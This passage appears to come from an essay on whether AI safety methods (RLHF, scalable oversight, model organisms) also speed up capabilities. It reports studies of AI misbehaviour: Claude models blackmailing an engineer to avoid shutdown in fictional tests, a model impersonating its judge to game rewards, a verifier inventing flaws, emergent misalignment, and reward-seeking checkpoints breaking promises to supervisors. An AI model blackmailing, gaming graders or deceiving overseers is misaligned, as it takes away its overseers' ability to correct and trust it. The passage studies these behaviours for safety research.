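InstructGPT's safety results were good but uneven. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic language. This last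 result follows from the training, because Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while producing the training data, even though they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

RLHF lowered the model's scores on several standard benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by also training the model to predict ordinary text, as in pre-training, during the reinforcement learning. With that change, the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three, and raters liked the model about as much as before.

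If benchmark scores are the measure, the first version passes the strict rule because it made the model worse, while the repaired version could fail because of its HellaSwag score. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax for a safety reason, since a high one encourages developers to use the more capable, unaligned model. Hendrycks and Woodside likewise thought that a safety method that reduced capabilities was less likely to find users. A reviewer who applied the rule literally would therefore choose the version less likely to make deployed systems safer.

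Much of the change also didn't show up in benchmarks. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers nearly 80% of the time over those of GPT-3 models fine-tuned instead on two large collections of standard language tasks.

These improvements took little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They presented this as an argument for investing in alignment, but a critic worried about acceleration could use the same conclusion to argue against it.

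### Did RLHF speed up AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. That month Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a defence of the work he and others had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020.

Christiano argued for RLHF on the grounds that researchers need to get basic methods working before they can study where those methods fail. More ambitious plans for supervising AI also learn a reward from an expensive human judge, so they need the same techniques. He did not think every improvement to RLHF was good for safety, and he wanted researchers to show that each project dealt with an important failure.

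On acceleration, he argued that RLHF was still not very important to AI companies' revenue and that imitation learning (supervised training on good examples) worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody was more certain to develop it. He guessed, very roughly, that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that RLHF was inevitable, because the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman's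 team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety.

The closest thing to an experiment was a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest difference. He credited ChatGPT's success more to its training as a conversational assistant, easy public access, and the public not having noticed how good language models had become than to this difference. But the two models may have differed in other ways, including their pre-training data. The comparison also can't show what would have happened without preference learning, because OpenAI had used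 human ratings to select the supervised model's training data too.

Habryka found further evidence in Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one well-informed observer guessed, then RLHF might be what makes a chatbot saleable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Nobody in the thread knew how Microsoft had trained it, so Sydney is weak evidence either way. A third commenter made what seems the best point. Supervised training may be nearly as good as RLHF at producing good answers, with RLHF's main advantage being that it prevents bad ones, which matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a product.

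Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than they first appeared to. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside the large technology companies, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano said he could probably accept. They still disagreed about timing. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does. He was also worried about the number of companies that had joined the race.

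These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, which would make RLHF's share a small part of his one to four weeks. Both men were guessing, but their estimates for RLHF range from days or weeks to a few months, and a safety benefit would not have to be enormous to outweigh either.

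Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a gap between what AI systems could do and what people realise or have paid for. Models would have seemed less useful than they were, and investment would have grown more slowly. Then somebody would have closed the gap, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt. Christiano preferred that transformative AI arrive when training runs already cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers at $1 billion could still increase their spending very quickly. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, so an early delay would help less than it seemed to.

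This argument depends on how much of the delay would be cancelled by faster progress later. Christiano claimed that such effects would cancel most of the benefit of a delay, not all of it. The argument is also in tension with his claim about imitation. If supervised training worked nearly as well as RLHF, then avoiding RLHF would have created almost no overhang. If RLHF was essential, avoiding it would have created a large overhang, but developing it also did more to accelerate AI. The two arguments can't both apply at full strength, so they are best read as covering different cases.

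In the same thread Christiano made two concessions that seem more damaging than most of his critics' arguments. One was that much of the follow-up research worked poorly on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate between AI systems to give interesting results with Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and meanwhile worked on methods that suited small models, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika advised in 2022.

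The other concession was that the main argument for a negative impact was about safety-minded people training large language models at all, more than about RLHF. Dario Amodei, who started a safety team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has since said that the team scaled up its models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, RLHF may have contributed to acceleration years before ChatGPT by giving safety researchers a reason to build bigger models, an effect that the estimates in weeks don't include.

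In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) thought that Christiano had only partly faced the problem. Nielsen argued that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work. In his view, if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post abuse, AI would have remained a minor news story. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. But he did not conclude that the work should stop. He saw a dilemma in which researchers either speed up a dangerous technology or give up the practical work that might make it safe. The strict rule would always require them to give up that work.

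### Moral values instead of task preferences

Hendrycks and Woodside proposed avoiding the dilemma by teaching models moral values instead of task preferences. They argued that "human preferences" in machine learning usually means preferences about tasks, such as which of two summaries is better, and that companies had collected such data for years to improve translation, advertising and search. These preferences can also be inconsistent, badly thought out and tied to a particular situation. The proposed moral values include the worth of wellbeing and autonomy, the wrongness of lying, and duties that come from promises or special relationships. Moral theories contain much less information about how to do tasks, so a model that learned them should gain less general ability.

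The goal was a score that reflects the reward formula's 0.41 for candour but not its 1.39 for competence. The two are hard to separate, because a model has to predict an act's consequences to determine whether it will harm someone. Hendrycks and Woodside also recognised this, and warned against teaching consequentialist ethics by building better general models of the world. Moral knowledge, as measured by the ETHICS benchmark, correlates closely with capability, though conduct in the MACHIAVELLI games does not.

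The best evidence on the proposal comes from Anthropic, which trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document that describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models behaved badly in certain fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an agent with access to company email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's shorter account of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

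The researchers traced most of the problem to a gap in preference training. Nearly all of the alignment data for Claude 4 was standard RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar role, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about AI. It behaved even worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

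They first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which the model did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the responses with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model rated conduct in such situations inaccurately. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

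A very different dataset did equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text. In these "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the moral dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. Claude wrote the responses and then rewrote them to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was much higher, at 19%. The resulting model also did best on the main measure of a broader alignment assessment, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

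Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none were aimed at the blackmail test. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This supports half of Hendrycks and Woodside's proposal. Teaching reasons and values changed behaviour in a situation where chat-based preference training had failed, and it needed little data. But Anthropic added this training to its existing methods rather than replacing them. The researchers say that it is no substitute for good reinforcement learning, and that they wouldn't expect it to stop a model from gaming rewards if the model's training encouraged that. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic reports no blackmail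 in any Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but it had trained Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test, so that model's perfect score is weak evidence of good character. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike the test it still misbehaved much more often than later models.

The other half of the proposal, that moral training adds little general ability, is untested here. The main results are misbehaviour rates and scores on questions about the constitution, not before-and-after scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. There are reasons to expect only a small gain. The difficult-advice set is tiny by the standards of language-model training, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the material it was then trained on, which therefore contained little new knowledge. But good advice about a power grid takes careful reasoning as well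 as good values, so training a model to give its best advice more often could bring out ability it already had, as in the example where accuracy rose from 50% to 80%.

### What each test would exclude

Whether InstructGPT passes the method test depends on how capabilities are measured. The original work passes on the benchmarks where scores fell, but fails on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list, which includes the instruction-following and helpfulness it was meant to improve. Since 2022, anyone proposing RLHF for a general assistant should expect the same gain, so a strict reviewer who accepts the list would have to reject the proposal. It could well pass the looser standard of differential progress, because InstructGPT roughly halved the rate of made-up information while most of the benchmark scores stayed level or fell. Constitution-based training might pass even the strict test, but someone would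 have to run the benchmarks to find out.

The correlation test counts against RLHF, because scores on preference benchmarks rise with capability. For the blackmail test, the result would depend on which models were included. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to blackmail than the less capable Sonnet 4, so capability and safety were negatively correlated within that generation. Later Claude models are more capable and better behaved, so a sample spanning the generations could show a strong positive correlation. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the training data and keeping the underlying model the same.

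RLHF fails a strict acceleration test on both Christiano's and Habryka's figures, because the test rules out even a few days of acceleration. Training that stops an AI agent from blackmailing people probably fails too, because customers will give more work to an agent they can trust. Excluding both would have been a serious loss for safety research. Researchers discovered that chat-based RLHF did not carry over to agents, which led Anthropic to change the safety training of its later models. They could discover this only by studying a capable model that had already been through RLHF.

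## Scalable oversight: supervising work that people cannot check

RLHF can teach a model only what its raters can recognise. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise such work. Even simple help can work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided.

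### Four ways to supervise a stronger model

In a debate, two AI models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each model gains when the other loses, so each has a reason to point out errors the judge would otherwise miss. The method relies on the hope that checking an objection is easier than thinking of it.

An AI critic helps a person check another model's answer by listing the faults it finds, and the person decides which of them are real.

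An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A solution with two sign errors that cancel out earns the full outcome reward but not the full process reward. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, one of the studies that made step-by-step grading known, showed that this feedback could improve mathematical reasoning, so the method had a capability externality from early on.

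In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one without any help. The stronger model learns from the weaker model's labels, including the mistaken ones, and researchers test whether it outperforms the weaker model.

### A better judge is a better teacher

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the judge rewards. If a judge can tell right from wrong on harder problems, developers can use it to train models on those problems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on oversight, also points out that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one. An oversight method that works is therefore likely to have a capability externality.

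The problem is plainest in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

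Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 0.6 of the gap. If it had copied its supervisor's labels exactly, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

The measure is partly informative about safety, because it shows whether a model learns what a fallible supervisor meant or learns the supervisor's mistakes. But all three numbers are accuracy scores on the task. With the supervisor and the ceiling fixed, the only way to recover more of the gap is to make the strong model more accurate.

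Burns and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-type models on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. With labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On predicting preferences, the task closest to real alignment training, strong models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models. A finding like this could change how a company trains its next system.

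"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argued that the weak supervisor doesn't need to teach the strong model anything new, only to bring out what it already knows. That may be true, but the method test would still record a gain, as it can with RLHF. A better defence is that anyone who has the correct answers can train on them and reach the ceiling directly, so on such tasks weak-to-strong training adds nothing to what developers can already do. But the 12 points would be new on tasks where nobody has the correct answers, which are also the tasks for which people need the method.

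Later researchers have used the set-up for both purposes. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reported plain test accuracy instead of the gap recovered, and in one setting its method raised accuracy from 42.4% to 53.7%. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found bigger improvements when the supervisor was closer in size to the student, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

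### Debate as a training method

The most informative recent experiment on debate comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model replaces the human rater. The judge here was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor the experiment.

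The same model wrote a solution as generator and then, as critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, the team also trained the model without a critic, and with rewards based on the correct answers instead of the judge's votes.

Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the generator didn't learn to do this, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy held up after its peak.

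Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with rewards based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap (2.1 / 4.7), measured from the run without a critic. The formula above instead measures the gap from the accuracy of the weak supervisor, Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the same problems by itself. By that formula, the model recovered about 76% of the gap with a critic and 56% without one.

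Two points of accuracy is a small externality compared with the difference between a model that impersonates its judge in nearly every answer and one that doesn't. This is the best evidence that oversight training can improve safety by more than it improves capability. Knowing how the training would go wrong also mattered, because in most real uses nobody has the correct answers, so nobody would have seen accuracy falling behind the rising reward.

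The result depended on careful tuning. When critics had no length limit, they won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text, so the team limited them to 50 to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, critics made up quotations, which the judge often accepted. Letting the generator reply improved the judge's verdicts, although some of its replies were accusations in capital letters. Mathematics also has definite answers, unlike most work that needs oversight.

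### Critics and graders in ordinary training

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT to help the people who reviewed code for ChatGPT's training. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. Contractors then rated competing critiques without knowing who had written them, and the team used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

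CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

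CriticGPT is a very good oversight result and an equally good capabilities result. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many of the hidden bugs. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had marked as flawless, and correcting such errors would improve the next model's training.

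Other researchers removed the human reviewer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to write whatever comments best helped another model correct its code. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision improved scores on hard programming benchmarks by up to 106%, without any change to the model that wrote the code.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the clearest use of oversight methods in ordinary reasoning training when it trained a mathematics model to write proofs. Rewarding correct final answers can't teach a model to do this, because a proof often has no final answer to check and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore had mathematicians mark sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They trained a verifier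 to review proofs and predict these marks, then used its marks as the reward for the model that wrote proofs.

They found that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the flaws, a familiar problem in oversight research. So they trained another checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and added its score to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the reviews, as scored by this checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the marks stayed the same.

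The proof-writer also had to mark its own work. Its reward, for output in the right format, was

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark × quality of its own review)

Suppose the model writes a proof that deserves 0.5. If its self-assessment gives that score and describes the flaws correctly, it earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it gives the proof full marks, its score is off by 0.5, and it earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. The training therefore rewards the model for reporting its mistakes, and more for correcting them first.

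The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. By the last two rounds of training, automatic marking had replaced marking by mathematicians. To make a model better at mathematics, DeepSeek built an overseer, a check on the overseer and an incentive for honesty.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls models that grade reasoning steps "a central component" of current methods for improving the performance of reasoning models. It also reports that a model trained only to judge whether final answers were right got better at checking the steps. Capabilities work therefore produces some skill at oversight as a side effect, and a safety project that claims differential progress has to improve oversight by more than that.

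*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. DeepSeek's verifier is a counterexample only if "oversight" refers to the technique rather than the reason for using it. Either way, the published record shows developers using parts of these protocols to make models more capable before it shows them using a complete protocol to keep models in check.

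### Late-stage capabilities under another name?

Ren and colleagues describe the objection that scalable oversight is capabilities research on a bottleneck the industry hasn't quite reached. On this view, developers can buy labels from ordinary workers today, but those workers won't know the answers needed to train superhuman systems. Progress will then stall unless somebody finds a source of feedback better than human judgement, and scalable oversight supplies it.

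They list the charge among intuitive arguments that shouldn't settle the matter, but they come close to endorsing it when they write that many scalable oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". They also note that people increasingly use the term for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores.

Capabilities researchers describe the problem in nearly the same words. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision: A Path toward Superintelligence*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask how reasoning models can keep improving once they outpace human supervision. Their survey covers learned graders, AI judges and rewards that need no human feedback. Like safety researchers, they warn about models that exploit their rewards.

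The reply is that capabilities researchers use these tools to improve a model's work, while oversight researchers use the same tools to help supervisors notice when the work is wrong or dishonest, whatever its average quality. A company deciding whether to let an AI system write security software needs to know how often its reviewers would miss a deliberate flaw, which programming tests don't measure. Ren and colleagues consider a version of this reply, the question of how else anyone could make sure that a superhuman AI wasn't writing subtly malicious code. They answer that tamper-resistant vulnerability detectors or AI lie detectors might be enough to check this. Such detectors may well help, but somebody would still have to find out whether they work on code that people can't evaluate, which is the original problem.

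The evidence for the charge is also less direct than it looks, because the high correlations for GPQA and QuALITY come from models answering the questions alone. An oversight experiment uses the questions to measure how much better a given judge does with help than without. Scores on a difficult question set have to track capability, or the set could not create a gap between the judge and the model.

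The charge applies to much of the published work on scalable oversight, but not to the problem itself. Whether it applies to a particular project depends on what the project measures.

### Measuring detection separately from ability

To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the model and the judge fixed, give the judge persuasive but wrong answers, and count how many it accepts. It would also have to count how many right answers the judge rejects, since a judge that rejects everything would never accept a wrong answer.

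A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its ability to detect wrong answers. If a judge approves every answer and the model is right 70% of the time, the judge is also right 70% of the time. If training then makes the model right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 90%, although it still detects no wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

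*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came close to the right design. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one condition the stronger model defended its answer unopposed, and in the other a critic could agree or disagree with it. The experiment involved no training, so no model became more capable.

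In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. Further argument after a single critique added almost nothing. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and debate had no effect. Judges in those pairs also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. One judge checked for itself in 16% to 31% of its correct verdicts with a critic, compared with 67% to 82% without one. A developer could test for both problems before relying on an AI judge.

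These were honest mistakes, however. To test for dishonesty, the model has to know the right answer and argue for a wrong one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, included a game of this kind, in which one model hides a backdoor in a working program and another inspects the code. They gave each model a rating for each role, as in chess, so that

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

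An overseer rated 400 points below the attacker has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. The researchers then estimated how skill in each role depends on general ability. In debates, judges improved with general ability but debaters did not. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

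Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the trusted overseer starts 400 points of general ability below the system it must oversee, allowing for intermediate models. They estimated 51.7% for debate and 10% for backdoors, with lower rates for stronger systems. The games are simple and the extrapolation is rough, but the backdoor estimate should matter to a company that plans to have a weaker model check a stronger model's code.

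The judge also needs to resemble the supervisor who will do the real work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges, while hearing from a single expert did not. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. The study recorded what judges believed before the debate. Without that record, a judge who already knew the answer would look like a success for the method. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the advisers resolve their differences cooperatively. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average and slightly hurt the stronger ones.

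Researchers should measure detection before they use the judge for training. They should then compare the resulting model with one trained on an answer key to the same accuracy. If the judge-trained model deceives its judge less often than the other model does, oversight has contributed something that accuracy alone would not. The closest comparison so far is between Kenton and colleagues' runs with and without a critic, but the accuracy of those runs differed by two points at the peak and by more later.

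### Verdicts under the three tests

Some scalable oversight research passes the method test and some fails. Elasky and colleagues' experiment passes because it changed no model. Debate training fails because the generator's accuracy rose from a little under 67% to about 75%. CriticGPT fails if finding errors in code counts as a general ability, as it seems to. Hendrycks and Mazeika's broader wording, which asks whether a method "can be used to" raise capabilities, would exclude even Elasky and colleagues' experiment, because their stated long-term aim is better rewards for training.

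GPQA and QuALITY fail the correlation test, and so does skill at judging debates. Keeping the capability gap between overseer and attacker constant doesn't fully solve this. Engels and colleagues' trends imply that if both sides became more capable by the same amount, judges would win more debates but overseers would catch fewer backdoors. Debate would then look like capabilities work and backdoor detection like safety work, although both measure whether a weak supervisor can catch a strong model.

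The strict acceleration test excludes almost all scalable oversight research. In mathematics and programming, a safety team's work may add little to capabilities, because developers can already check many answers automatically and have built their own graders. In research planning or experimental design, where no answer key exists, a reliable judge could remove an obstacle to more powerful AI. But developers without one can still train models on these tasks using an unreliable judge, as in the run without a critic, and they would have no answer key to reveal that the model had learned to fool the judge.

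## Model organisms: building misaligned models to study them

Kenton and colleagues could see that their model was fooling its judge because they had the correct answers. Researchers who suspect a commercial model of having a hidden aim have no answers to check against, because nobody knows for certain what the model's aims are. Model organisms are a way around this problem. Researchers pick a failure they think could arise, train a model to show it, and study when it appears, how far it spreads and what removes it. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can also check whether a test for the fault works.

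Researchers usually build model organisms by fine-tuning an existing model on a modest amount of text. This makes the work cheap, and it is the main reason to expect most model organisms to add little to general capabilities.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant put security flaws into its code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. When they asked the fine-tuned model a chosen set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently picked up the bad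 intent implied by the original examples, as well as a habit of writing flawed code.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it isn't limited to code or GPT-4o. According to the review of earlier work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), others have produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A very small change to the weights can be enough to cause it. Affected models can still refuse directly harmful requests, so a company that checked a fine-tuned model only for refusals could miss the problem.

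Some questions also bring out far more misalignment than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a learning schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere, but found no strong example. They also found that the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might therefore be able to predict which questions will bring out misalignment, but it probably can't prevent that misalignment by adjusting the learning schedule.

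### An auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a goal into a model and other teams try to find out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, using a model they had trained to do whatever reward models tend to overrate and not to reveal this goal. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the goal. They had access to the weights and the training data, and some of their clues came from reading the model's internals. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not discover the goal.

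The exercise involved only four teams and one model, so it is more a case study than a measurement. But governments have to decide what access to give outside inspectors, and they have little other evidence of this kind. Nobody could run the same exercise on an ordinary commercial model, because if a team found nothing, the model might not have had a hidden problem.

### Whom is the model trying to please?

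*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study using model organisms. It is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The study is about reward-seeking, which can arise during reinforcement learning, when an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may become reward-seeking, working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

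To tell whether a model is trying to please the grader or another party, researchers have to make the two disagree. They could put the conflict in the prompt, but capable models may recognize it as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated one such conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and fine-tuned two copies of each model on them. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI leadership that preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither style is better, so any consistent difference between the copies had to come from whom each was trying to please.

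They measured the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(*P*₁ / (1 − *P*₁)) − ln(*P*₂ / (1 − *P*₂))

*P*₁ is how often one copy uses a style when it believes the grader likes that style, and *P*₂ is how often the other copy uses the same style when it believes the grader dislikes it. A positive gap means the model uses the style more when it believes the grader likes it. Log-odds are better than percentages here because a style the model already uses 95% of the time can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

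To check that the method gave the right answer before using it on a model with unknown aims, the researchers built three organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An earlier version of the method, which used documents about only one party's wishes, failed this check. When the leadership-pleasing organism read that European law favoured a style, it reasoned that the leadership must want to follow European law, and it adopted the style. The measured shift was therefore about the same whichever party the documents described. Using documents that set two parties' wishes against each other largely fixed this. On short Python tasks, the grader-pleasing organism used a style 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it than when users did. The user-pleasing organism still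 leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, since the unmodified model already favoured the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its reasoning skills. These versions had no safety training. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

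The most worrying result is that, late in training, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought would score well. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one.

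Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues found that neither explanation accounted for the change. They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

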